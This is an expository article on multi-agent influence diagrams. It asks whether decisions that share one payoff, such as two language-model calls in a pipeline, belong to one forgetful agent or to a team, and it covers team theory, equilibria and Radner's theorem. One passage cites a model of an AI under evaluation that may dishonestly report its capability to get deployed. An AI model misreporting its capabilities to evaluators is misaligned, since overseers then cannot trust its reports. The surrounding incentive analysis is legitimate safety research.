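# One Agent with Imperfect Recall or a Team with a Common Payoff: Assigning Decisions to Agents in Influence Diagrams

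## Influence diagrams and the question of who owns each decision

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows which quantities are random, which someone chooses, what information is available at each choice, and what the payoff depends on. Decision analysts developed these diagrams for a single decision-maker. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended them to games with several players. AI safety researchers now use both kinds to work out what a trained system has an incentive to do.

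An engineer can draw most of such a diagram by checking when each component runs, what input it receives and how the scoring works. It is harder to tell which agent makes each decision. If several components each make a decision and a single score covers them all, they could be one agent with imperfect recall acting at different times, or separate agents with the same goal. The arrows are the same in both cases, so the modeller has to choose.

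### A pipeline with two model calls

The question comes up even in a very small AI pipeline. A fair coin sets a bit Z to 0 or 1. A first call to a language model reads Z and writes a one-bit message X. A second call reads only X and outputs a bit X'. The score is 1 if X' equals Z and 0 otherwise.

The diagram of this pipeline has four nodes. Z is a chance node, whose value follows a known probability distribution. X and X' are decision nodes. The score, U, is a utility node, whose value is a fixed function of the nodes that point to it. Arrows into chance and utility nodes show dependence, and U depends on Z and X'. Arrows into decision nodes are information edges, which show exactly what information is available when each decision is made. The information edges here are Z → X and X → X'. Nearly every difficulty with this pipeline arises because there is no arrow from Z to X'.

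A decision rule gives the probability of each action at one decision node for each possible observation there. The rule for the first call consists of p₀ and p₁, the probabilities of writing 1 when the bit is 0 and when it is 1. The rule for the second call consists of q₀ and q₁, the probabilities of outputting 1 after a message of 0 and after a message of 1. An agent's policy is the collection of decision rules for all its decisions. If the agent randomises independently at each decision, the policy is behavioural.

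Once every decision has a rule, no choices remain open, and the diagram becomes an ordinary probability model. Its expected utility is the payoff averaged over everything random. When Z is 0 the pipeline scores with probability 1 − q₀ − p₀(q₁ − q₀). When Z is 1 it scores with probability q₀ + p₁(q₁ − q₀). Averaging the two gives

EU = ½ [1 + (p₁ − p₀)(q₁ − q₀)].

The first difference measures how strongly the message depends on the bit, and the second measures how strongly the output depends on the message. The expected score is 1 if both calls copy their input or if both invert it, since two inversions cancel. It is 0 if one copies and the other inverts, and ½ if either ignores its input. If the first call is noisy, with p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.2, and the second copies, the expected score is 0.85.

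None of this arithmetic depends on who chose the rules.

### Where ownership enters

A multi-agent influence diagram must specify who owns each decision. Koller and Milch's definition begins with a set of agents. Each agent has its own decision variables, whose values it chooses, and its own utility variables, whose sum it tries to maximize. Chance variables belong to no agent. The definition adds the arrows and probabilities after all the variables. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) express the same idea as a partition in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, where every decision node and every utility node belongs to exactly one agent. This ownership assignment is an input to the definition, and the formalism does not derive it from the arrows or the numbers.

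In Hammond and colleagues' running example, a company uses an AI system to decide whether to hire a worker, whose temperament the system cannot observe. Their diagram has two players, the worker and the hiring algorithm, and the algorithm receives the company's payoffs. Treating the algorithm and the company as one player is sensible, but it is a modelling choice, and one that is natural to make without comment.

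The message pipeline allows two assignments of decisions to agents. In the one-agent model, the pipeline is the only agent and owns X, X' and U. Its policy consists of both decision rules, four numbers in all, which it chooses to maximise the expected score. The second call is the same agent at a later time, when it no longer has the bit it read earlier.

The team model has two agents. The first owns X and picks p₀ and p₁. The second owns X' and picks q₀ and q₁. It never saw a bit, so it has none to forget. Both agents receive the score. A utility node can have only one owner, so the diagram strictly needs two, U₁ and U₂, with the same incoming arrows and the same function. When two utility nodes have the same parents, Koller and Milch draw them as one diamond in two colours.

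The payoffs often show which decisions belong to different agents. In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) model an AI system under evaluation that reports its capability level to a human, who then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if it is deployed and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. Because these payoffs differ, hardly anyone would assign both decisions to one agent. When a pipeline has a single score, the payoffs don't show whether its decisions belong to one agent or several.

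Some diagrams deliberately leave open who owns each decision. In 2001, Lauritzen and Nilsson introduced the limited-memory influence diagram in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*. Older influence diagrams assumed "no forgetting", meaning that the decision-maker still knew later whatever it had once known. Lauritzen and Nilsson dropped this assumption and used the arrows into each decision to show all the information available there. They noted that the result covers "multiple or forgetful decision makers". Their diagrams have one joint utility and no owners, so they don't distinguish between the two cases.

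### Forgetting, and not knowing whether one has already decided

An agent has perfect recall if, at each decision, it knows everything it observed and did at its earlier decisions. Formally, we can order its decisions D₁, …, Dₘ so that whenever j < k, Dₖ has information edges from Dⱼ and from every node with an information edge into Dⱼ.

If one agent owns both decisions, the message pipeline fails this condition. Z was available at X, so X' would need arrows from both X and Z. It has only the one from X, which means the agent has forgotten Z by the time it chooses X'. Putting X' first does not help, because X has no arrow from X'. If two agents own the decisions, the condition holds trivially, because each agent makes only one decision and has no earlier one to remember. The missing arrow from Z to X' then means that Z is ordinary private information of the first agent.

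*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of imperfect recall. An agent is forgetful if it does not remember an earlier observation or action but has a separate decision rule for each decision. It is absent-minded if it cannot tell whether it has already made a decision, so one rule must govern several decisions. Each use of the shared rule is an independent random draw, so a rule that picks 1 with probability 0.3 can pick 1 the first time and 0 the second.

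They illustrate the difference with Bob, who is playing matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In the forgetful version Bob submits a move in advance and has to confirm it on the day of the game, by which time he has forgotten what he submitted. He knows perfectly well that this is the confirmation, so he can have one rule for submitting and another for confirming. In the absent-minded version the coin starts heads up and Bob may turn it over. Seeing heads, he cannot tell whether he has already decided to leave it alone, so he decides again, by the same rule. The two ordinary influence diagrams are identical. Both lack an arrow from Bob's first decision to his second, and only the number of rules separates the cases. (The best-known case of this kind is the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell which of two motorway exits she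 is approaching.)

In Lauritzen and Nilsson's main example, a pig breeder tests a pig for a disease each month and decides whether to pay 100 kroner for an injection. After four months a healthy pig sells for 1,000 kroner and a diseased one for 300. The test detects the disease in 80 per cent of sick pigs and clears 90 per cent of healthy ones, so past results would be useful, but the breeder keeps no records. He is forgetful rather than absent-minded only because he knows the pig's age, which lets him follow one rule in the first month and a different one in the third. The diagram would also fit the team model, with three vets who each see the pig once and leave no notes.

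Two decisions can share a rule only if they have the same possible actions and the same possible observations. Perfect recall rules this out, because each later decision then has strictly more information than the one before. The message pipeline allows it, because both calls take one bit and return one bit. The two calls can still follow different rules if the second call's prompt identifies the task as decoding a message. But if the same model receives a bare bit under the same prompt both times, the inputs don't distinguish the two calls, so p₀ = q₀ and p₁ = q₁. These equalities result from how the pipeline is built and hold under either ownership assignment.

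Fox and colleagues also apply this vocabulary to teams whose members communicate imperfectly. In their usage, a team is forgetful when a member does not know what a teammate saw or did. This treats memory as belonging to the team, although neither of the two agents in the team model of the pipeline has individually forgotten anything.

### Which rules depend on which

With several agents, "maximise expected utility" doesn't fully specify what each agent should do, because each agent's payoff depends on the rules the others follow. The standard replacement is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can raise its own expected utility by switching policy while the others keep theirs. With one agent, this reduces to maximising expected utility. Because an equilibrium only has to withstand changes to one agent's policy at a time, which agent owns each decision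 determines how many decision rules may change together.

To find equilibria, or to say anything about incentives, an analyst needs to know which quantities carry information about which others. Often the arrows settle this without any numbers, through a test known as d-separation. Take two nodes, a path between them (ignoring the direction of the arrows), and a set W of nodes whose values are known. There are two ways for W to block the path:

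- The path contains a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, and the middle node B is in W.
- The path contains a collider A → B ← C, and neither B nor anything downstream of B is in W.

If W blocks every path between the two nodes, they are d-separated and therefore independent given W. In the pipeline, the message X d-separates the bit Z from the output X'. X blocks the chain Z → X → X', and the collider at the score U blocks the path Z → U ← X' because the score is unobserved. So once the message is known, the output gives no further information about the bit, whatever rules the two calls follow.

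Colliders are less intuitive because observing a common effect links causes that were otherwise unrelated. Fire and burnt toast can each set off a smoke alarm, and ordinarily finding burnt toast doesn't change the likelihood of a fire. Once the alarm has gone off, though, finding burnt toast makes a fire less likely.

Koller and Milch use d-separation to test whether one decision strategically relies on another, meaning that the best rule at the first can change when the rule at the second changes. The test adds a parent to the second decision to represent its rule, then looks for an unblocked path from that parent to the inputs of the utilities that the first decision can affect, given the first decision and what is observed there. If there is no such path, the first decision does not rely on the second. Finding a path means that the reliance holds for some probabilities and payoffs, but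 not necessarily all.

In the pipeline, each call relies on the other. The first call should copy the bit if the second copies the message, and invert the bit if the second inverts the message. The second call also relies on the first, even though it observes the message directly. Koller and Milch explain why with a small card game in which one player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and a second player sees only the bet. The second player needs to know the first player's betting habits to judge what the bet implies about the card.

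What the second call should infer from the message also depends on the first call's rule. After reading a 1, the second call should assign probability p₁ / (p₀ + p₁) to the bit being 1. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.2, this is about 82 per cent, so the second call should output 1. If the two values are swapped, the probability falls to about 18 per cent, and the second call should output 0 after reading the same message. The message is a collider on the path between the bit and the first call's rule, and conditioning on it opens that path.

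A mechanised graph shows these relationships explicitly. It adds a node for each variable's governing rule, which is a decision rule for a decision and a probability distribution or payoff function for any other variable. Each new node points to the variable it governs. Each decision-rule node also has an incoming arrow from every rule that matters to it. In the pipeline's mechanised graph, the two decision-rule nodes point at each other. The coin's distribution has an arrow to the second call's rule, because how to interpret a message depends partly on how likely each bit was beforehand. It has no arrow to the first call's rule, because the first call sees the bit. Absent-mindedness also becomes visible, as a single decision-rule node with arrows to two decisions.

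Fox (2024) explains in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* that the arrows between rules depend on both the system and how the modeller assumes agents choose their rules, so a different standard of rationality can add or remove some arrows. The arrows just described follow Koller and Milch's criterion.

The same graph also defines sufficient recall, which an agent has if the arrows among its own decision-rule nodes form no cycle. This condition is weaker than perfect recall, and it bears on whether an equilibrium in behavioural policies has to exist. In the message pipeline, two decision-rule nodes form a cycle. Sufficient recall fails if one agent owns both nodes, but holds if each node has a different owner, because neither agent then has a cycle among its own nodes. The arrows between the nodes are the same in both cases, and only the ownership assignment differs.

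### Why the assignment matters for AI

Influence diagrams began as an aid to people making decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to "understand and predict the behaviour" of machine-learning systems trained to optimise an objective. In one example, a model predicts university applicants' grades. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the grade, and gender affects neither. The arrows alone show that an optimal predictor may have an incentive to use the school, and through it to respond to race, but has no incentive to use gender. Another example is a recommender system scored on clicks, where the worry is that it gets more clicks by changing what users think.

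This kind of result is valuable because it can be derived before anyone trains or deploys the system. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes the method as working out from a causal graph what the agent has an incentive to do. "The agent" is unambiguous when the graph contains one decision, but with a second decision, someone has to specify whether it belongs to the same agent. Everitt and colleagues restrict their theorems to the single-decision case, though they mention an existing way to extend the method, which is to fix the rules for the later decisions and then analyse the one that remains. In the message pipeline, this means fixing the second call's rule and asking what the first call should do in response. A member of a team faces this problem, whereas an agent that owned both calls would choose both rules.

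Recent papers on composite systems differ in whether they model one agent or several. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, want to model computing systems built from many subsystems, some of them intelligent, but they define their models for a single agent and leave multiple agents to future work. *TodyComm* (2026) describes a language-model system in which several agents work on a task over multiple rounds and the system learns which of them should communicate. It presents the system as a multi-agent influence diagram but states that no Nash equilibrium applies, because the agents collaborate and learn centrally.

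That does not follow under Koller and Milch's definition, in which an equilibrium needs agents, policies and payoffs. The payoffs may be identical, and it doesn't matter how the policies were produced. The remark is easier to understand if the central learner owns every decision, but then the diagram has one agent, and the equilibria are that agent's best policies. *TodyComm* seems to use the team model for its diagram and the one-agent model for its account of equilibrium.

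Such a slip can affect conclusions as well as wording. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the causal model behind a safety analysis is often "just assumed by the modeler", and that a wrong model can lead to wrong conclusions about safety. They propose using experiments to identify the agents instead.

Still, the assignment need not matter for every question. Detwarasiti and Shachter's *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* (2005) considers teams whose members agree on beliefs and preferences but cannot share all their information, and represents such a team as a single rational individual with imperfect recall. If that substitution is legitimate, the two models must give the same answer to at least some questions.

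## Why a forgetful agent and a team can have the same best plan

Economists studied groups with a single goal decades before anyone drew them as influence diagrams. Marschak (1955) introduced the team in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* as a particularly simple form of organisation and a first step towards understanding other forms. He and Roy Radner developed the theory in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*. A team in their theory faces the same problem as a single forgetful agent, as long as each decision has its own rule.

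### What a team has to choose

People in an organisation usually control different actions, have different information and want different things. Members of a team also control different actions and have different information, but they have the same goal, as Ui explains in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (2008). They also assign the same probabilities before anyone observes anything. Radner (2018) places team theory between individual decision-making and game theory.

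Arrow (1982) states the general problem in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*. Each team member learns something about a set of unknown quantities and acts on what it has learned. The task is to choose all the members' rules for acting together, in advance, so that the expected outcome is as good as possible.

Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, writes this down compactly. Let s be the state of the world, with probability p(s), and let ηᵢ(s) be what member i observes in that state. The functions η₁, …, ηₙ together form the information structure. Member i's rule dᵢ turns its observation into an action, and u is the payoff that everyone receives. The problem is to choose d₁, …, dₙ to maximise

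J(d₁, …, dₙ) = Σₛ p(s) · u(s, d₁(η₁(s)), …, dₙ(ηₙ(s))).

Each rule takes only its own member's observation as input, a condition Arrow calls informational feasibility. Without it, every member could act on everything the others saw, and the team would be no different from a fully informed planner.

In Arrow's example, several managers each control one resource. A unit of joint output uses one unit of every resource, so the smallest contribution sets the output and anything contributed above that amount is wasted. Each resource also has a less valuable outside use. Each manager knows their own supply but not the others'. Arrow shows that every manager should contribute their supply up to a fixed ceiling, the same for all managers, and put the rest to outside use.

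Suppose there are two managers, with independent supplies spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each resource is worth ¼ per unit outside joint production. Arrow's condition for the best ceiling y is then (1 − y)² = ½(1 − y), which gives y = ½. The expected payoff is about 0.354, compared with 0.25 with no joint production and about 0.417 if both managers knew both supplies. Each manager can apply its rule without hearing from the other, but whoever sets the ceiling has to consider both managers.

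### The same problem as a diagram

In Arrow's example, nobody observes anything a teammate has done, so the team is what Varaiya calls static. The message pipeline is not static, because the second call reads what the first call wrote. Teams like this are harder to analyse. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the observations are linear and the payoff is a concave quadratic, a static team has a best plan made of linear rules. This need not be true when members observe the effects of each other's actions.

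Lauritzen and Nilsson's limited-memory influence diagrams cover both kinds of team. For any complete outcome x, meaning a value for every chance and decision node, Lauritzen and Nilsson multiply one factor per node:

f(x) = (product of the chance nodes' probabilities) × (product of the decision rules' probabilities).

Each factor depends only on the node's own value and the values of the nodes with arrows into it. The expected payoff J is the sum of f(x) · U(x) over all outcomes x, where U is the total payoff. In the message pipeline, f(x) is the product of ½ for the coin, the first call's probability of its message, and the second call's probability of its output.

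The pig breeder's problem is small enough to solve by comparing every plan. Each month has two possible test results and two possible actions, which makes four deterministic rules a month and 4³ = 64 plans over three months. The best plan is not to inject in the first month, and to inject in the second and third months exactly when that month's test is positive. This plan has an expected value of 727 kroner. A breeder with full records could expect 729, so forgetting costs about 2 kroner.

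A lone breeder without records and three vets who leave no notes can choose from the same 64 plans, and each plan is worth the same to both. The general argument extends this observation.

### One function and one set of plans

In *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, Detwarasiti and Shachter replace a whole team with one individual who has imperfect recall. A general proof would justify this step, and it takes only a few lines when each decision has its own rule.

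Suppose a diagram has decisions 1 to n, and let Rᵢ be the set of all decision rules for decision i. The arrows into decision i determine Rᵢ because they fix what a rule can take as input.

In the one-agent model, the agent can choose any combination of rules in R₁ × … × Rₙ, and it wants the combination with the highest J.

In the team model, member i chooses a rule from Rᵢ, so the possible combinations are again R₁ × … × Rₙ. Everyone receives the same payoff, so each combination gives every member an expected payoff of J. The team optimum is the combination with the highest J.

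Both models therefore maximise the same function over the same set, so they have the same best score and the same best plans, whatever probabilities and payoffs the diagram contains.

The argument requires the individual to be forgetful. An agent with perfect recall would have extra arrows into its later decisions, and so a larger set of possible rules for each of them, and the comparison would be between two different diagrams. Between one decision and the next, the individual must forget whatever one team member could not pass on to another. This is odd when the members act at the same time in separate rooms, because the individual must read the evidence in one room, act on it, and forget both the evidence and the action before entering the other.

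Varaiya had already noted that, once the information structure is fixed, finding a static team's best rules raises no new conceptual issues beyond the single-agent case. More recent work takes for granted that a team can be treated as one player. For example, *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) introduces its running example as a one-player game, although in it Alice and Bob each choose a side of their own coin.

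Randomizing decision rules can't raise the best score. If we vary only the probabilities that one rule assigns to actions after one observation, J is a weighted average of the scores from choosing each action with certainty. An average can't exceed its largest term, so moving all the probability to the best action never lowers J. Doing this for every observation and decision in turn gives a deterministic plan at least as good as the original. Fox and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any agent that is not absent-minded, with the other agents' policies held fixed.

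The noisy version of the message pipeline scored 0.85. Raising p₁ from 0.9 to 1 increases the score to 0.9, and then lowering p₀ from 0.2 to 0 increases it to 1. Tossing a shared coin beforehand to choose a plan doesn't help either, because the resulting score is only an average over deterministic plans.

### Two screeners

Two automated screeners each read one of two independent fair bits, Z₁ and Z₂, and each either raises a flag or doesn't. The score is 1 if the flags differ when both bits are 1 and match in every other case. Otherwise the score is 0. This scoring rule is artificial, but it makes the right action for each screener depend on something that only the other one knows. (Physicists know the problem as the CHSH game.)

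A screener can follow one of four deterministic rules: never flag, always flag, copy its bit (flag on a 1) or invert it (flag on a 0). The table gives the expected score for every pair of rules.

| First screener | Second never flags | Second always flags | Second copies | Second inverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Always flags | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Copies | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
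| Inverts | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The best score is 3/4, and eight of the sixteen pairs reach it. Each of these pairs fails on exactly one of the four bit combinations. If neither screener ever flags, for example, the pair fails only when both bits are 1.

No pair can succeed on all four combinations of bits. F₁(0) denotes the first screener's flag after reading a 0, and so on. The flags must match when the bits are 0 and 0, so F₁(0) = F₂(0). They must also match on 0 and 1, so F₁(0) = F₂(1), and on 1 and 0, so F₁(1) = F₂(0). All four values are then equal, so the flags also match on 1 and 1, where they should differ.

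In the team model, one member picks the row and the other picks the column. In the one-agent model, the agent picks the cell, reads Z₁, sets the first flag, forgets both, reads Z₂ and sets the second flag. Both models have the same table and the same best score of 3/4.

If the second screener also knows the first bit and the first flag, it can score 1 every time by repeating the first flag unless both bits are 1, in which case it chooses the opposite flag. The two new arrows represent perfect recall for a single agent and full disclosure by the first member for a team. The score rises by a quarter in both cases because the shortfall came from the missing arrows, not from who owned the decisions.

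Missing arrows do not always lower the best score. Detwarasiti and Shachter note that a team may be unable to reach the perfect-recall optimum except in special cases, and the message pipeline is one of those cases. The second call does not receive the original bit, but the message can carry all the information needed, so the best score is 1 even without the missing arrow.

Comparing every plan soon becomes impractical. A screener that reads ten bits has 1,024 possible observations, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ deterministic rules. A fast method that always works probably doesn't exist either. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) relies on the result that the two-member team problem is NP-hard even when each member has only two actions. In *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012) prove a similar result for deciding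 whether any plan scores above a given number, even in diagrams without loops in which no variable has more than three values.

The two models pose the same optimisation problem, so calling the team a single agent doesn't make the problem easier to solve. People switch readily between the two descriptions, as an example from Mauá and colleagues shows. A fire dispatcher decides which of three units to send out. Each unit costs 1, and the operation earns 3.5 if all three go and nothing otherwise. Sending all three yields a net 0.5, while sending two yields −2. One person makes every decision, yet Mauá and colleagues describe this as essentially a team coordination problem.

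### What the proof takes for granted

The proof depends on each decision having its own rule. If the two screeners are the same model with the same prompt, only the four deterministic pairs on the table's diagonal remain. The set of plans is then no longer a product of separate sets, and the forgetful agent and the team can have different best plans. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats team games and games with imperfect recall as equivalent, but excludes absent-mindedness. It covers only "timeable" games, in which every player knows how many actions have come before and so can't mistake a later decision for an earlier one.

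A common prior is also necessary, and Varaiya calls it crucial to the theory. Suppose the first screener believes each bit is 1 with probability 0.1, while the second believes the probability is 0.9. If neither screener ever flags, the plan fails only when both bits are 1, so the first screener expects it to score 0.99 and the second expects 0.19. If the first copies and the second inverts, the plan fails only when both bits are 0, so the first expects 0.19 and the second expects 0.99. The screeners want the same thing but disagree about the best plan, so there is no single J for the team to maximise. A single agent avoids this problem as long as its beliefs about the bits are the same at both decisions.

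The payoffs must be identical too, because a shared interest in the result is not enough. Ui describes a simple firm whose members split the total value equally while each pays their own costs. Suppose there are two members, and some effort would add 10 to the total value but cost the member making it 6. A sole owner would make the effort and gain 4, but the member would not, because their share of the added value is only 5. Ui also notes that more information always helps people with a common goal but can leave people with different goals worse off.

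Finally, someone has to choose the rules jointly, as a whole combination, but it doesn't matter who. In Groves's *Incentives in Teams* (1973) the members choose the rules, whereas Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a central authority choosing them. If the screeners instead choose separately, the first might copy, expecting the second to invert, while the second copies, expecting the first never to flag. Each rule belongs to a best pair, but together they score only 1/4.

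The equivalence therefore concerns the best attainable score. Members who each adjust their own rule may not reach it, since they may stop at a person-by-person optimum, where no member can improve the score alone. Choosing rules jointly can improve results substantially in practice. *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* (2026) treats communication under tight message limits as a team problem of Marschak and Radner's kind, and finds that designing the senders' codes jointly raises the team's accuracy by 18 to 39 percentage points across domains.

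### Paying for communication

So far the arrows have been fixed, but team theorists also want to know which arrows are worth having. According to Arrow, Marschak introduced team theory to bring the cost of information into the study of how organisations allocate resources. Earlier researchers on decentralised planning looked for procedures that sent as little information as possible but still reached the fully optimal allocation, so there was no real trade-off between the quality of a decision and the cost of informing it.

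With two managers, telling each one both supplies raises the expected payoff from about 0.354 to about 0.417, a gain of exactly 1/16, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than that. Arrow also considers partial disclosure, in which each manager sends the centre an imperfect signal about its supply, and the centre works out a new ceiling and sends it back. He says that the gain from a better signal can be computed in any particular case, but that little can be said about it in general.

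Varaiya states the problem as maximising V(η) − C(η), where V(η) is the highest expected payoff attainable under an information structure η and C(η) is the cost of that structure. He thinks a better question is when one information structure is at least as good as another for every possible payoff function.

In the screener example, suppose a channel carries the first bit to the second screener but flips it with probability e, where e is at most ½. An optimal plan is for the first screener never to flag, and for the second to flag when its own bit and the received bit are both 1. This plan fails only if the second screener's own bit is 1 and the channel flips the other bit, so the expected score is 1 − e/2. With a 10 per cent error rate, the score is 0.95. At e = ½, the received bit is pure noise and the score is ¾, the same as without a channel. If using the channel subtracts c from the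 score, the team benefits only if c is less than ¼ − e/2.

All of this also applies to a single agent, with memory in place of communication. The channel becomes a note that the agent writes to itself and may later misread, and c becomes the cost of keeping the note. The proof still holds because a message is another node in the diagram. The team description mainly makes it more natural to treat the channel as something to design and pay for.

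Experiments with language-model teams give some idea of how difficult the design can be. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built decision problems from legal, financial, medical and software documents and identified a minimal set of facts needed to solve each one. Across the eight models they tested, the average success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread across a team than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when team members had to find their facts in the source documents.

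The comparison that produced the 22.9-point gap changes who knows what, so the gap isn't just the difference between the one-agent model and the team model. The equivalence applies only when the information at each decision stays the same. A single model with all the facts is closer to the second screener who knows both bits. The members of the TeamGym teams could talk to one another, so a team with a large enough message budget and good enough rules could have passed every fact to the final decision-maker. The gap partly measures how far the models were from doing so.

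The best way to organise the conversation also depended on how the facts were distributed. On the legal problems, Park and colleagues compared having each speaker pick the next one with having everyone respond at once. Taking turns was 3.9 points better when the whole team started with one fact in common, but 9.8 points worse when the team included an extra member who had no relevant fact.

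## Equilibrium: which changes of plan are tested

The one-agent model and the team model have the same best plans, but an equilibrium of the team model need not be one of them. A plan is an equilibrium if no agent can improve on it by changing only its own policy. An agent that owns every decision can change all the rules together, so an equilibrium has to do at least as well as every other plan. In the team, each member owns a single rule, so an equilibrium only has to do at least as well as the plans that differ from it in one rule.

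A team optimum passes both tests, because no plan does better. But a plan can pass the team's test without being optimal. Team theorists call any plan that passes the team's test a person-by-person optimum, meaning that no single member can improve the result by changing only its own rule. Detwarasiti and Shachter point out in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* that this is the same as a Nash equilibrium of a game with identical payoffs.

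### Solving the message pipeline

In the message pipeline, let a = p₁ − p₀ stand for how strongly the message depends on the bit, and b = q₁ − q₀ for how strongly the output depends on the message. Both lie between −1 and 1, and the expected score is ½(1 + ab).

If one agent owns both calls, it picks a and b together. Its highest possible score is ab = 1, which it reaches by copying twice (a = b = 1) or inverting twice (a = b = −1). These are its only equilibria.

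In the team model, the first call has to take b as given. If b is positive, its best rule is to copy, and if b is negative, its best rule is to invert. If b is 0, every rule gives the same score. The second call is in the same position with respect to a. This leaves three kinds of equilibrium:

- Both calls copy, and the score is 1.
- Both calls invert, and the score is 1.
- Both calls ignore their input, and the score is ½.

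Suppose the first call always writes 0 and the second always outputs 0, so the pipeline is right half the time. If only the first call changes, and copies the bit, the second still outputs 0. If only the second call changes, and copies the message, it still outputs 0 because the message is always 0. Neither change raises the score on its own, but making both would double it. Economists call this a "babbling" equilibrium.

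Without a penalty for using inputs, the team can leave babbling one call at a time. The second call can start to copy without lowering the score, and once it does, copying at the first call raises the score. A small penalty prevents this. Suppose the pipeline loses 0.05 for each call that uses its input. Babbling still scores 0.5, copying at only one call scores 0.45, and copying at both scores 0.9. Each member now does better to ignore its input as long as the other does, while a single owner would still switch both rules and score 0.9.

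### Sufficient recall

The trouble arises partly because neither rule can be settled before the other. If the pipeline had an extra arrow from the bit to the second call, the second call's best rule would be to output the bit, whatever the first call did. An analyst could fix that rule and then work out the first call's rule.

Without the arrow, the two decision-rule nodes form a cycle in the mechanised graph. Fox and colleagues find the same cycle in a job-market example with the same structure. In that example, an applicant who knows whether she is hardworking sends a costless signal to an employer.

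A single owner of the pipeline owns the whole cycle and so lacks sufficient recall, whereas each team member has it trivially because it owns only one node. Fox and colleagues state that an equilibrium in behavioural policies always exists when every agent has sufficient recall, which covers the team version but not the one-agent version. The one-agent version still has equilibria because the best plan is always one, though there may be none when the game includes an opponent. Without sufficient recall, however, the single owner cannot solve for its rules one at a time in a reliable order.

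Assigning the calls to different agents doesn't remove the circularity. Fox and colleagues also define a stricter condition, sufficient information, which rules out any cycle among the decision-rule nodes, regardless of which agent owns them. The pipeline fails that condition under both assignments.

### Radner's theorem

In some teams a person-by-person optimum has to be a team optimum as well. Radner proved the main result of this kind in 1962, and Ui restates it in terms of payoffs. The theorem applies to static teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes. It has these conditions:

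- Each action is a real number from an interval.
- In almost every state of the world, the payoff is concave and differentiable in all the members' actions taken together.
- The expected payoff has an upper bound, and it stays finite under small changes to the plan in question.

Concave means that the payoff from the average of two action combinations is at least the average of their payoffs. Under these conditions, a plan is a team optimum if it satisfies the first-order condition, which says that for every member i and every observation y,

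∂/∂aᵢ E[u | ηᵢ = y] = 0.

Here aᵢ is the member's action, u is the common payoff and ηᵢ is what the member observes. A person-by-person optimum satisfies this condition whenever its actions lie strictly inside their intervals, because if the condition failed, some member could gain by changing its action slightly.

The requirement about small changes is hard to check in practice. Yüksel and Saldi (2017), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, give a later version by Krainak, Speyer and Marcus whose conditions are easier to check, and add that the optimum is unique if the payoff is strictly concave.

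The proof is short, and Mahajan and Yüksel, in *Team Decision Theory*, sketch it for costs rather than payoffs. Let d* be the plan that satisfies the first-order condition and d any other plan. Because the payoff is concave, the gain from switching can't exceed what the slope at d* predicts:

J(d) − J(d*) ≤ Σᵢ E[(∂u/∂aᵢ) · (dᵢ − dᵢ*)].

The right-hand side has one term per member. Given what member i observes, its change dᵢ − dᵢ* is a fixed number, and the slope that multiplies it averages to zero. So every term is zero, and no plan does better than d*. Differentiability allows a joint change to be split into separate changes by each member, and concavity rules out any further gain from making the changes together.

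A small example shows the theorem at work. Two members each observe one of two independent random numbers, z₁ and z₂, both of which average zero, and the payoff is

u = −(a₁ + a₂ − z₁ − z₂)² − a₁² − a₂².

The two members want their actions to add up to the total of the two numbers, z₁ and z₂, but large actions reduce their payoff. If the second member's action averages m₂, the first member's best reply is a₁ = (z₁ − m₂)/2, which averages −m₂/2. Each reply halves the size of the average, so taking turns brings the members towards the team optimum, a₁ = z₁/2 and a₂ = z₂/2, whatever rules they start from. Neither member needs to consider a joint change.

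Without differentiability, a concave payoff can have a person-by-person optimum that isn't a team optimum. In Arrow's example from the previous section, the smaller of the two managers' contributions sets the joint output. That payoff is concave, but it has a kink wherever the two contributions are equal. If one manager contributes nothing, any contribution from the other produces no joint output and wastes the resource. So it is a person-by-person optimum for both to contribute nothing, which is worth 0.25, although the team optimum is worth about 0.354.

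### Why the theorem doesn't cover discrete pipelines

The theorem doesn't cover the message pipeline. The pipeline's actions are bits, which can't change by small amounts, so the payoff has no derivatives with respect to them. We can instead treat the probabilities p₀, p₁, q₀ and q₁ as the choices, but then the payoff isn't concave. Copying twice and inverting twice both score 1, so a concave payoff would be at least 1 halfway between these plans. At that point every probability is ½, and the score is only ½.

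The pipeline isn't a static team either. Yüksel and Saldi describe a construction due to Witsenhausen that turns many non-static teams into static ones by moving the dependence between members into the payoff. In the pipeline, we can let the second call read an independent fair coin Y instead of the message, and give the team a score of 2 if Y equals the message and the output equals Z, and 0 otherwise. Y equals the message half the time, so every plan keeps its original expected score. The team is now static, but its payoff depends on a product of the two calls' choices, which prevents it from being concave.

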